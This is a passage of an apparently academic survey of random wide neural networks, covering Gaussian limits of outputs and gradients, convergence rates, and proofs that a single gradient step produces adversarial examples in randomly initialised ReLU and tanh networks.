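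Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, handles such dependences with tensor programs, a formal language for computations built from matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions. This language can express both the forward computation of f and backpropagation. When backpropagation reuses a weight matrix in transposed form, Yang applies Gaussian conditioning. Earlier work had assumed that one could replace the transposed matrix with an independent copy. Yang proved that this replacement gives the correct dot products between gradients in the wide limit if the output weights have mean zero and are independent of the other weights. For a fully connected network, the result requires only that the activation function have a derivative, possibly with jumps, that grows no faster than a power of t, so it covers the ReLU. The replacement can fail if the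 output is a plain average of the last layer's neurons, as the single-input formula did when every output weight was +1/√m.

With fresh copies, the mean of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is the product, over the hidden layers, of E[σ′(u)σ′(v)], where u and v are distributed as in the kernel recursion. At finite d, this is correct up to terms of order 1/d.

The dot products alone do not give the joint distribution of outputs and gradients. In *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2021) proved that the output and the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which is the input gradient when there is one output. The proof assumes a twice-differentiable activation function with bounded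 derivatives. They left deeper networks open because the tensor programs framework did not yet cover the Jacobian.

Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, extended the joint limit to any fixed depth. For each neuron, their recursion tracks the input sum and its derivatives with respect to the d coordinates of x, which makes d + 1 numbers. The derivative of a neuron's output is σ′ times the derivative of its input sum, so values and derivatives can pass through the network together. The kernel becomes a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix, and Kim and Yang prove that its entries are the original K and its first and mixed derivatives. They require σ, σ′ and σ″ to be Lipschitz continuous. Tanh meets this condition, but the ReLU does not because its slope jumps.

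For deep ReLU networks, Favaro and colleagues prove that the outputs and first derivatives at any finite set of nonzero inputs converge jointly to a Gaussian limit if the limiting covariance matrix is invertible. Without biases, this condition fails for the output and all d partial derivatives at one input, because f(x) = ∇f(x)·x makes one of these d + 1 quantities redundant. They therefore use only the derivatives in the d − 1 directions orthogonal to x. These derivatives and the output still determine the whole gradient.

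### Convergence rates

The rate of convergence depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Convex distance is defined the same way, but only over events of the form "the vector lies in a given convex set". A Wasserstein distance is the average gap between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired as closely as possible. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the root-mean-square gap instead.

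At one input, Favaro and colleagues bound both the total variation and the Wasserstein-1 distance by a constant divided by m, for the output or for any single derivative. They prove that no faster rate is possible for the output but give no such lower bound for derivatives. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the exact single-input law provides one. A large-m expansion of the density of a gradient coordinate orthogonal to x gives a total variation distance from the Gaussian of about 0.9/m. At m = 1,000, the Gaussian approximation therefore changes the probability of any event involving only this coordinate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

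For several quantities at once, their bound is of order 1/√m in convex distance, and they conjectured that the true rate was 1/m. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, reached 1/m in both total variation and Wasserstein-2 distance. Their theorem covers one quantity per input, either the output or a derivative, and again requires an invertible limiting covariance matrix. The improvement comes from treating the mean and the fluctuations of the random covariance separately. The mean differs from the limit by about 1/m. The fluctuations are about 1/√m, but their first-order effects cancel because they go in both directions, leaving only the squared fluctuations, which are of order 1/m. Celli and Peccati show that the rate is optimal for outputs, but leave open whether it is optimal for derivatives.

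An adversary can choose any input in a region, so bounds at a fixed list of inputs do not cover the worst case. For smooth activation functions, Favaro and colleagues construct the network and a copy of the limiting process together, so that the largest gap between them over a ball of inputs has a root-mean-square size of order m^(−1/8). The same rate holds for derivatives up to any fixed order. It is slow, since halving the bound takes 256 times the width. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) improves the rate to m^(−1/2) on any closed and bounded set of inputs, but only for function values, one hidden layer and polynomial activation functions.

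Two other recent papers allow non-Gaussian weights but bound only the outputs. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) gives a bound of order m^(−1/2) for Lipschitz activation functions, in Wasserstein distance at one input and, under further conditions, in convex distance at several. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) does not require an invertible covariance matrix, but its bound gets worse quickly with depth. For weights with all moments finite, the bound shrinks roughly as m^(−1/6) with one hidden layer and m^(−1/36) with two, so halving it with two layers requires about 70 billion times the width. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute this slow rate to their method and expect the true rate to be better.

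| Work | Weights | Compared at | Rate | Includes derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | One input | 1/m | Yes |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Finitely many inputs | m^(−1/2) | Yes |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian | Finitely many inputs | 1/m | Yes |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | A ball, smooth activation | m^(−1/8) | Yes |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Gaussian | Any closed, bounded set, polynomial activation, L = 1 | m^(−1/2) | No |
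| Celli | General | Finitely many inputs | m^(−1/2) | No |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | General | Finitely many inputs | about m^(−1/6^L) | No |

### Fixed and growing input dimension

These rates all apply to a fixed input dimension d as the widths grow, and their constants depend on d. This is a serious limitation for gradients, which have d coordinates. In the convex-distance bound of Favaro and colleagues, the constant grows like the number of compared quantities to the power 65/24, an exponent they describe as an artefact of the proof. For a full gradient with d = 784, the bound would drop below 1 only at about 5 × 10¹⁵ neurons per layer, even ignoring the constant's other dependence on d.

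The single-input law gives a more realistic requirement. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the random scale contributes 5/m to the relative variance of the squared norm, and the Gaussian vector itself contributes 2/d. The first term is small compared with the second only if m is much larger than d. If m and d grow in proportion, each coordinate still becomes Gaussian, but the full vector does not, because its squared norm varies more than a Gaussian vector's would.

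When the weights are non-Gaussian and the input dimension d is fixed, each first-layer neuron adds up only d weighted coordinates, so its input sum stays non-Gaussian however wide the hidden layers become. The starting kernel in Hanin's recursion therefore depends on the shape of the first layer's weight distribution, and this dependence remains in the infinite-width limit.

A large d also lets the covariance formula predict the angle between two gradients in a single network. At fixed d, the gradients are random vectors even at infinite width, so the angle varies from one draw of the weights to the next. When d is large, their dot product is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so it concentrates around its mean.

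### Gradients at two inputs of a ReLU network

For one hidden layer of ReLUs, a direct argument gives the average dot product at every width. Only neurons that are active at both inputs contribute to it on average, because the products of different output weights average to zero. A neuron is active at both x and x′ if its weight vector, projected onto the plane of the two inputs, falls in a wedge of angle π − θ out of the full 2π. The length of a Gaussian weight vector is independent of its direction and has mean square 1. Therefore

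E[∇f(x)·∇f(x′)] = (π − θ)/(2π).

Dividing by the mean squared norm, 1/2, gives 1 − θ/π. When m and d are large, this is approximately the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For inputs 18 degrees apart, the cosine is about 0.9. For orthogonal inputs it is about 0.5, and with d = 784 and very large m it varies by about 0.03 between draws. Two images with no negative pixel values are at most 90 degrees apart, so at these sizes their gradients have a cosine of about 0.5 or more, even if the images have nothing in common. The correlation disappears only for opposite inputs, x and −x, because their gradients depend on disjoint sets of neurons.

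The ReLU can be split into a linear part and an even part, σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, and this explains why orthogonal inputs share half their gradient direction. The network splits in the same way:

f(x) = ½ aᵀWx + ½ (a₁|w₁·x| + … + a_m|w_m·x|).

The first part is a random linear function, with the same gradient, ½Wᵀa, at every input. The second part is even, meaning it takes equal values at x and −x. Its gradient has about the same length as the linear part's, but its gradients at orthogonal inputs are uncorrelated. The linear part contributes 1/4 to the average dot product for every pair of inputs, and the even part contributes (1 − 2θ/π)/4.

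A second hidden layer adds a factor to the product formula, which depends on the angle between the first layer's outputs. For orthogonal inputs, these outputs have cosine 1/π, an angle of about 71 degrees. The second factor is therefore about 0.60, which lowers the cosine between the gradients from 0.50 to 0.30.

### A perturbation direction shared by all inputs

The gradients of a ReLU network with one hidden layer share the component ½Wᵀa, so a step in a single direction can change the output at nearly every input. The vector Wᵀa has length about 1, and its dot product with ∇f(x) is about 1/2. To first order, a unit step along Wᵀa therefore changes the output by about 0.5 at almost any input, compared with 0.71 for a unit step along the gradient at that input. The median step needed to change the output's sign is √2 times longer along the shared direction, 0.95 instead of 0.67.

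For example, when d = 784, moving every input by 2.8 (one tenth of its length) in the direction of −Wᵀa lowers every output by about 1.4. Since the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.71, this makes about 95 percent of the positive ones negative, on average over draws of the weights. Negative outputs become more negative, and changing their sign takes a step in the opposite direction.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this alignment for many inputs at once in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*. They attach a label y = ±1 to each input and perturb the input by one gradient step that increases the error for that label. For an untrained network, the labels can be arbitrary. Each perturbation is a negative multiple of y∇f(x), so if every gradient has a positive dot product with Wᵀa, a linear classifier with weight vector −Wᵀa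 recovers every label from the perturbations alone.

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues first replace the activation pattern with independent coin flips. The dot product ∇f(x)·Wᵀa then has mean 1/2, and its variance is mainly the sum of a term of order 1/m and a term of order 1/d, so it is small only when the width m and the input dimension d are both large. With d = 784 and m = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so zero is about ten standard deviations below the mean. They then use Gaussian conditioning to handle the true activation pattern.

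The coin-flip model is exact at a single input, by the sign symmetry that Bartlett and colleagues use. So ∇f(x) is the sum of a random half of the vectors a_iw_i, and Wᵀa is the sum of all of them.

Concentration bounds sharper than Chebyshev's inequality make the failure probability for n inputs at most a constant times n(e^(−c₁d) + e^(−c₂m)), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of inputs can therefore be exponentially large in the smaller of d and m, whereas Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, would cover far fewer than d inputs. We would learn little about networks from a result limited to small n, because any n < d linearly independent vectors are linearly separable for every choice of labels.

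A second theorem extends the result to lazy training, in which a wide network fits its data while its weights stay close to their initial values. The direction Wᵀa, computed from the initial weights, still separates the perturbations after training. Zhang and colleagues guarantee an initial dot product of at least 1/32 and bound the effect of neurons that switch on or off during training by 1/log m. The theorem is about extremely wide networks, because 1/log m is smaller than 1/32 only when the width m exceeds e³², about 80 trillion.

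The effect appeared in experiments at ordinary widths. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with a learning rate of 0.001 to keep it near its initial state. At every stage from initialisation to the end of training, a linear classifier perfectly fitted the labels of one-step perturbations of the training images and did well on perturbations of test images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so linear independence cannot explain the fit. The same kind of classifier could not fit the original images well. With a learning rate of 0.1, which moves the weights much further, the fit was no longer perfect, but the perturbations were still easier to classify than the images. These tests used the signs of the gradient coordinates instead of the gradient itself, which the theorems do not cover.

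### A continuous but rough gradient field

The dot-product formula also gives the amount by which the gradient changes between nearby inputs. For one hidden layer of ReLUs,

E‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖² = 1/2 + 1/2 − 2(π − θ)/(2π) = θ/π.

The mean squared change in the gradient is proportional to the angle θ, so the change is of order √θ. For a function with a well-behaved second derivative, it would be of order θ. The ReLU gradient's change shrinks more slowly as θ goes to zero because neurons switch on or off. Each neuron has probability θ/π of being active at exactly one of the two inputs, in which case its entire contribution a_iw_i appears or disappears. These contributions have random signs, so the typical size of their sum grows as the square root of the number of neurons that switch.

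Suppose d = 784 and m = 1,000, and move the input by a distance of 1 along the sphere of radius √d. The angle is 1/28, so about 11 ReLU neurons switch. Each contributes a vector of length about 0.03, and together they change the gradient by about 0.11, or 15 percent of its length. For tanh the change is about 3 percent. Halving the distance halves the change for tanh but reduces it only by a factor of √2 for the ReLU. The change also shrinks as the dimension grows, because the same step covers a smaller angle. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the ReLU gradient changes by about 4 percent.

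At finite width, the gradient of a ReLU network is constant except where a hidden unit switches on or off, and there it jumps. As the width tends to infinity, the jumps become arbitrarily small and frequent. Along an arc of the sphere, each coordinate of the limiting gradient behaves locally like Brownian motion, a random path that is continuous but nowhere differentiable and whose mean squared displacement is proportional to elapsed time. The limiting network output therefore has a continuous gradient away from the origin, but no second derivatives. A proof of local linearity can rely on bounding second derivatives for a smooth activation function, but not for the ReLU.

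The averages in this calculation apply to two inputs fixed before the weights are drawn. An adversarial step depends on the weights, and an adversary can search the points within reach for one where the gradient differs unusually strongly from the gradient at x. A bound that covers such a point must hold simultaneously for all points in a neighbourhood of x.

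## Proving that one gradient step flips the sign

Three papers from 2020 and 2021 proved that one small gradient step flips the output's sign, by controlling the gradient at every point near x simultaneously. The first covered networks whose layers get narrower with depth, the second covered networks with a single hidden layer of almost any width, and the third covered networks with any fixed number of hidden layers.

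### The error of a gradient step

A large gradient at x does not guarantee a nearby sign change, because the gradient may shrink or turn before the output reaches zero. A large Lipschitz constant guarantees even less, since it only means that the function is steep somewhere, and an explanation of adversarial examples has to describe the function near the given input. Bartlett and colleagues therefore argue that theorems about the large Lipschitz constants of trained networks cannot explain why adversarial examples are so common and easy to find.

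The general bound on the error of a linear approximation takes a simple form for a gradient step, as Bubeck and colleagues show. Choose a target change s in the output, and take the step u = s∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖², which has length |s|/‖∇f(x)‖. If f were linear, the output would change by exactly s. In general,

|f(x + u) − f(x) − s| ≤ |s| · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where the maximum runs over all v no longer than u.

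To prove this, we follow the output along the step with g(t) = f(x + tu). The slope g′(t) = ∇f(x + tu)·u equals s at t = 0. At any other t it differs from s by [∇f(x + tu) − ∇f(x)]·u, whose absolute value is at most the norm of the change in the gradient times the step's length. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the inequality.

### Three bounds that are enough together

A proof that the step flips the sign then needs three bounds that hold together with high probability, for some numbers A and G:

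- |f(x)| ≤ A,
- ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ G,
- ‖∇f(x + u) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ G/3 for every u of length at most 2A/G.

Daniely and Mehalel use these proportions to sketch their proof for convolutional networks. Suppose f(x) is positive. A step of length 2A/G against the gradient lowers the output by at least (2A/G) · (G − G/3) = 4A/3, which is more than A, so the output becomes negative.

The first two bounds concern a single fixed input and follow from the distribution of the gradient at that input. At fixed depth, A and G are constants, so the step has constant length, while the input has length √d. The third bound concerns infinitely many points, and proving it takes most of the work and requires nearly all of the restrictions on width.

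Local linearity would not be enough without the other two bounds, because it makes the linearised distance accurate but not necessarily short. Bartlett and colleagues mention, for example, a training method that keeps networks nearly linear around each input and still makes them robust to single gradient steps.

### Shrinking layers and gradient flow

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020. It covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before, so that m_ℓ/m_{ℓ−1} tends to zero as d grows, where m_ℓ is the width of hidden layer ℓ and m₀ = d. For any fixed nonzero x, with probability tending to 1, gradient flow from x changes the output's sign within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow is the continuous path that follows the gradient (or its negative) at each point, and gradient descent with very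 small steps approximates it.

Because the flow adjusts its direction as the gradient changes, the proof requires only a lower bound on the gradient's length along the whole path.

Daniely and Schacham derive this from a property they call surjectivity. A k × n matrix W is c-surjective if the image of the unit ball under W contains the ball of radius c. Equivalently, ‖bᵀW‖ ≥ c‖b‖ for every vector b. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each weight matrix in this way, from the output towards the input, so a c-surjective matrix leaves the gradient at least c times as long as it was.

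In a ReLU network, inactive neurons delete columns from the next layer's weight matrix, and which columns they delete depends on the input. Daniely and Schacham therefore call W (c₁, c₂)-surjective if every submatrix containing at least a fraction c₁ of its columns is c₂-surjective. They prove that, for any c₁ > 0, a random Gaussian k × n matrix has this property for some constant c₂ > 0 if k/n is small enough. The failure probability is exponentially small in n.

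For a fixed unit vector b, the entries of bᵀW are n independent Gaussians of variance 1/n. Even the smallest c₁n of their squares very probably add up to more than some positive constant, so the length of bᵀW stays above a positive constant no matter which columns the inactive neurons delete. Daniely and Schacham extend this to every b with a covering argument, which uses a finite set of unit vectors chosen so that every unit vector lies close to one of them. In k dimensions the size of this set is exponential in k, while the probability of failure at each vector is exponentially small in n. A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, therefore gives a small total only if k is well below n, which is why the proof requires shrinking layers.

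The rest of the proof bounds the number of neurons that can switch off near x, where ‖x‖ = √d. Each layer stretches distances by at most a constant factor, so moving a distance of order √log d from x changes the vector of input sums in any layer by at most order √log d. The squared changes in a layer therefore add up to at most order log d. A neuron whose input sum at x is above a positive constant c can switch off only if that sum changes by at least c, which adds at least c² to the total. So at most order log d of these neurons can switch off. Neurons that switch on can be ignored, because extra columns never shorten bᵀW.

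Enough columns therefore survive throughout the region to keep the gradient's length above c₂^(L+1). Following the flow for a distance of √log d / c₂^(L+1) changes the output by at least √log d, which is very probably more than |f(x)|. As written, the counting argument also requires the last hidden layer to be much wider than log d.

With one hidden layer, the theorem applies only when m is much smaller than d. The proof uses the surjectivity of W, which fails when m > d because W then has more rows than columns, so some nonzero b gives bᵀW = 0. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the theorem remains true even when the layers do not shrink, and that a similar theorem holds for convolutional networks.

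### One hidden layer with a smooth activation function

Bubeck and colleagues replaced the flow with a single step and, for one hidden layer, allowed widths far greater than d. Their first theorem covers any non-constant activation function σ for which both σ and its derivative σ′ are Lipschitz continuous. Tanh is an example. Let γ be the allowed probability of failure. There are constants C₁ to C₄, which depend only on σ, such that if

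m ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(m/γ) log(1/γ),

then a gradient step with target change C₃√log(1/γ), in the direction of zero, flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ. The length of the step is at most C₄√log(1/γ). For a fixed γ, the second condition allows any subexponential width.

A rough calculation with second derivatives shows why the gradient barely changes. The second derivative of f in the direction of a fixed unit vector v is

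Σ_i a_i σ″(w_i·x)(w_i·v)²,

where the sum runs over the m neurons. The factor (w_i·v)² is about 1/d and the output weights a_i = ±1/√m have random signs, so the sum is about 1/d. It takes exponentially many directions in d to cover the unit sphere. Among that many quantities with roughly Gaussian tails, the largest is about √d times the typical size. So the second derivative is at most of order 1/√d in every direction, and a displacement of length R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d. This is small compared with the gradient's own length until R approaches √d, the length of the input.

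A displacement fixed in advance also changes the gradient by about R/√d, so the worst case and the typical case are of the same order. When m is much larger than d, the matrix of second derivatives resembles a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, for which the worst direction changes the gradient only about twice as much as a typical one. An adversary therefore gains little by searching near x for a point with an unusual gradient when the activation function is smooth and the layer is wide.

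The full proof does not use σ″, which need not exist everywhere. The length of a vector is its largest dot product with a unit vector, so the change in the gradient over a displacement u is the maximum, over unit vectors v, of

Φ(v, u) = Σ_i a_i (w_i·v) [σ′(w_i·x) − σ′(w_i·(x + u))].

The proof begins with one fixed direction v and one fixed displacement u of length at most R. Let β be the Lipschitz constant of σ′. The bracket is then at most β|w_i·u|, which is typically no more than βR/√d, and w_i·v is about 1/√d. The terms are independent with mean zero, so Bernstein's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − γ,

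Φ(v, u) ≤ (4βR/d) · √log(1/γ) · (1 + √(log(1/γ)/m)).

Next comes a covering argument over directions and displacements together. An ε-net is a finite set of grid points such that every pair (v, u) lies within ε of one of them. Since v and u have d coordinates each, a net with at most (10R/ε)^(2d) points is enough. For the bound to hold at all of them with total failure probability γ, the failure probability at each one must be at most γ divided by the number of points. This replaces log(1/γ) in the bound with

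2d log(10R/ε) + log(1/γ).

For d = 784, R = 1 and ε = 1/1000, the net has about 10^6272 points. But the bound depends only on the square root of the logarithm of this number, so for γ = 1 percent the factor √log(1/γ) rises from about 2 to about 120. In general, this factor grows to about √d times a logarithmic term, which changes the 1/d for a single pair to the 1/√d of the rough calculation.

The last step controls Φ between the grid points. Bubeck and colleagues bound each neuron's contribution separately and add up the absolute values. Moving by ε can change each of the m contributions by up to about βRε/√m, so the total is at most about βRε√m. They choose ε = 1/m to make this small. The final bound is

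max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + u)‖ ≤ 20βR · [√(log(Rm/γ)/d) + log(1/γ)/√m],

where the maximum runs over all u of length at most R.

The restriction to subexponential width comes from this choice of ε. A wider network needs a finer grid with more points, and the logarithm of the number of points brings log m into the bound. The bound is small only if log m is much smaller than d. The random signs of the output weights would make most of the m contributions cancel, but adding up absolute values ignores this. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that a better estimate here might remove the restriction for smooth activation functions.

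### What changes for the ReLU

For the ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1, so a neuron contributes to Φ only if it switches on or off between x and x + u. For a fixed u of length R, the probability of this is at most of order R√(log d/d). Most terms are therefore zero, and Bernstein's inequality gives

Φ(v, u) ≤ 2√(log(1/γ)/d) · [(2R√(log d/d))^(1/4) + √(log(1/γ)/m)].

The union bound over the grid again introduces a factor of about √d. For wide networks, the resulting bound shrinks only like d^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the typical change for a displacement fixed in advance shrinks like d^(−1/4). The difference comes from a crude estimate of the moments in the proof.

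Φ is harder to control between grid points. The ReLU gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches, so Φ has no Lipschitz constant to bound how much it changes there. Bubeck and colleagues instead count how many neurons can switch within ε of a grid point.

Neuron i can switch within ε of x + u only if |w_i·(x + u)| is at most ε‖w_i‖. Since ‖w_i‖ is about 1, this has probability of order ε. The neurons are independent, so the probability that s or more of them can switch in the same cell is at most about (mε)^s. The number of cells grows like ε^(−2d), so by a union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one cell is at most about m^s ε^(s − 2d). If s is larger than 2d, a fine enough grid makes this probability tiny. Bubeck and colleagues take s = 4d and ε = R^(−4/3)m^(−4), and conclude that very probably no cell contains more than 4d neurons that can switch.

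For very wide networks, a bound of order d on the number of neurons that switch is about the best possible. Each neuron switches on a hyperplane through the origin, and in d dimensions, d − 1 such hyperplanes typically meet in a line. Near a point on that line, all d − 1 neurons can switch within an arbitrarily small distance.

The contributions of 4d given neurons add up to a vector of length about 2√(d/m), because their signs are random. The identity of the switching neurons depends on the weights, so the proof takes another union bound, over all of the roughly m^(4d) possible sets, at the cost of a factor of about √log m. The complete bound on the change in the gradient is

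20 · (R log²(Rm) √(log d/d))^(1/4) + 40 · √(d/m) · log(Rm).

The second term is small only if m is larger than d by a logarithmic factor. The first version of the paper therefore required m ≥ C d log² d for the ReLU. Since Daniely and Schacham needed m much smaller than d, neither theorem covered networks with m close to d.

In the published version, Bubeck and colleagues closed this gap with a second argument for widths up to d log³ d, which refines the count that Daniely and Schacham used. At most a fraction of about 2/log³ d of the neurons have an input sum within 1/log³ d of zero at x. Any other neuron can switch only if its sum changes by more than 1/log³ d. For a displacement u, the squared changes add up to at most ‖W‖²‖u‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, so few of these neurons can switch either. Together, at most 300m/log³ d neurons switch anywhere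 within a distance √m/log⁶ d of x. A union bound over all sets of this size then limits the change in the gradient to 60/log d, without a grid of displacements.

The resulting ReLU theorem has the same conclusion as the one for smooth functions, under the conditions

m ≥ C₁ log⁶(d) log(1/γ), d ≥ C₂ log³(d) log(1/γ), d/log d ≥ C₃ log⁴(m) log(1/γ).

The last condition allows widths up to about exp(d^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues state that a modified proof would allow widths up to exp(d^ρ) for any ρ below 1/2, which is still less than the smooth theorem allows. They also extend their results to Gaussian output weights and to networks with biases. For the ReLU, they note that the proof could replace the gradient step with a step along Wᵀa, the direction that the gradients at all inputs share.

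These theorems describe what happens as d grows, and their constants are far too large for practical sizes. For tanh and a failure probability of 1 percent, the published proof allows a step of length up to about 430, whereas the median linearised distance is 0.62. Its bound on the change in the gradient over such a step becomes small enough only when d and m both exceed 30 billion. For the ReLU, 60/log d falls below the gradient's typical length of 0.71 only when d is above 10³⁶. In simulations with one hidden layer, however, a single step flipped the sign in every trial once d and m were larger than about 50.

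### Several hidden layers

Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number L of hidden layers. Let m_min and m_max be the smallest and largest of the numbers d, m₁, …, m_L. If

m_min ≥ c₁ (log m_max)^(c₂) log(1/γ),

then for any fixed nonzero x, with probability at least 1 − γ, some gradient step of length at most c₃‖x‖√(log(1/γ)/d) flips the sign. The new output is also at least as large in absolute value as the old one. The layers can widen or narrow in any order. For example, it is enough for every width to be at most a fixed power of every other, once all of them are large.

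The proof compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a nearby point y by changing the activation pattern one layer at a time. Write D_ℓ(x) for the mask of layer ℓ at x. With two hidden layers,

∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = W₃D₂(x)W₂ [D₁(x) − D₁(y)] W₁ + W₃ [D₂(x) − D₂(y)] W₂D₁(y)W₁,

with the gradients written as rows. Multiplying out the right-hand side produces four products, two of which cancel. With L hidden layers the same telescoping gives L terms. In term j, the layers after layer j use the masks of x, the layers before it use the masks of y, and layer j contributes the difference between its two masks.

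The part of term j that comes after layer j depends only on x. It acts as a random vector with a uniformly distributed direction because of the sign symmetry of the weights. Its length is very probably at most about 2^L, and this length is spread fairly evenly over the neurons of layer j. The difference between the masks keeps only the entries of neurons that switch between x and y, so if few neurons switch, it removes most of the vector's length.

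The part before layer j depends on y, so the proof must bound it for every nearby y at once, which again requires a grid. Suppose d = 10,000 and the hidden layers have 100 and 5,000 neurons. A grid over a ball of inputs has a number of points exponential in 10,000 or more. Concentration in a layer of 5,000 neurons fails with probability around e^(−5,000), which is too large for a union bound over such a grid. But the second hidden layer receives only the 100 outputs of the first, so the image of the ball there has at most 100 dimensions. A grid over this image has a number of points exponential in about 100 times a logarithm, which is easily small enough for the union bound to work.

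Bartlett and colleagues call the narrowest layer before layer j, counting the input as a layer, the bottleneck for layer j. Its width determines the size of the grid. The proof works forward through the network and starts a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than all the layers before it. Until the next such layer, every layer is at least as wide as the current bottleneck, so its concentration is strong enough for the union bound with an extra factor of about √(L log m_max). This factor enters at each layer, which is why the theorem contains powers of log m_max that grow with depth.

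The proof also has to show that a small ball around x stays small as it passes through the network. In each layer, the ball's image stays within a controlled distance of the image of x, and the image of x stays well away from zero. The counts from the two earlier papers then apply with the bottleneck's width n in place of d, so in each later layer up to the next bottleneck, at most 4n neurons can switch within one grid cell.

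For the change between x and y in layer j, there are two cases. When layer j is not much wider than its bottleneck, the proof counts switching neurons as Daniely and Schacham did. When it is much wider, the proof follows the covering argument of Bubeck and colleagues. In both cases, every y within a distance

R = √m_min / (L log m_max)^(80L)

of x satisfies

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ C^L / (log m_max)^L

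for some constant C. The radius depends on the narrowest layer instead of on d, so one narrow layer reduces the region in which the proof guarantees near-linearity. The step that flips the sign has constant length at fixed depth, so R only has to exceed a constant. This is why m_min can be as small as a power of log m_max.

The theorem holds with c₁ = (C₁L)^(c₂), c₂ = C₂L and c₃ = C₃^L, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are absolute constants. The bound on the step's length therefore grows exponentially with depth, although the linearised distance does not.

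The width condition is much more demanding. The written proof assumes that m_min is at least (CL log m_max)^(240L) log(1/γ). With two hidden layers the exponent is 480, which would require widths above 10^1,700 even if all the layers had the same width and CL were 1. The theorem establishes that one gradient step is enough in the limit of large widths at any fixed depth, but not how wide a network has to be.

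### Gaps that later work closed

| Work | Network | Widths covered | Gap left | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Layers that do not shrink | Bubeck and colleagues for one hidden layer, Bartlett and colleagues for any fixed depth |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth, one hidden layer | Any subexponential width above a constant | Exponential width | Montanari and Wu |
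| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | About log⁶ d to exp(d^0.24) | Greater widths | Montanari and Wu |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of log m_max | Greater widths, growing depth | Montanari and Wu for width |

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width by no longer requiring f to be nearly linear in every direction. They also did not need a grid over a ball of displacements.

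*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* partially answers Daniely and Schacham's conjecture about convolutional networks. It proves that nearby sign changes exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, but gives no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel prove their single-step theorem only for smooth activation functions, but conjecture that it also holds for the ReLU.

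Depth is the least settled condition, because Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity declines between networks of fixed depth and networks so deep that their output usually has the same sign everywhere.

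## A proof that works at any width

The theorems based on covering arguments all require subexponential width, which left open whether this restriction came from the networks or from the proofs. Bubeck and colleagues listed exponential width as an open problem. They suspected that this case was fundamentally different, at least for the ReLU, because such a network should behave much like its Gaussian process limit. They knew that this limit was already well understood when the activation function is a Hermite polynomial (one of a standard family of polynomials). In that case, the limit is a spherical spin glass, a model from statistical physics, and earlier work had found that it has the same nearly linear landscape at short range.

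Montanari and Wu proved that a gradient step flips the sign at any width, provided m and d are both large. The width can grow more slowly than log d or faster than any exponential in d. They had found the previous width limit puzzling because it could suggest that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones. This would be odd, since other work had studied networks with one hidden layer, linearised around their initial weights, and found that their accuracy on new data approaches that of the infinite-width kernel once there are more parameters than training samples.

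### Linearity along one direction

To show that a gradient step works, it is enough to know f at two points, x and the end of the step. Earlier proofs controlled the gradient at every point of a ball around x, which is much more than this requires. Montanari and Wu study only the pair f(x) and f(x′), where

x′ = x − τS∇f(x),

τ is the sign of f(x), and S is a fixed step size. S multiplies the gradient, so the step has length S‖∇f(x)‖, which for one hidden layer of ReLUs is about 0.71S.

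The proof is difficult because the direction of the gradient step depends on the same weights as the function. If a step u were fixed in advance, the entries of Wu would be independent Gaussians, each of typical size ‖u‖/√d, and the output would barely change. The gradient step has a much larger effect because it is correlated with W, so a proof has to account for this correlation while keeping the Gaussian calculations simple.

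### Gaussian conditioning

According to *Tensor Programs I* (2019), the mathematician Erwin Bolthausen introduced Gaussian conditioning to solve a set of equations from statistical physics. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) then applied it to algorithms that recover a signal from a small number of measurements. These algorithms repeatedly multiply by the same random matrix, so their later inputs depend on it. Bolthausen's idea was to find the distribution of the matrix given the results so far.

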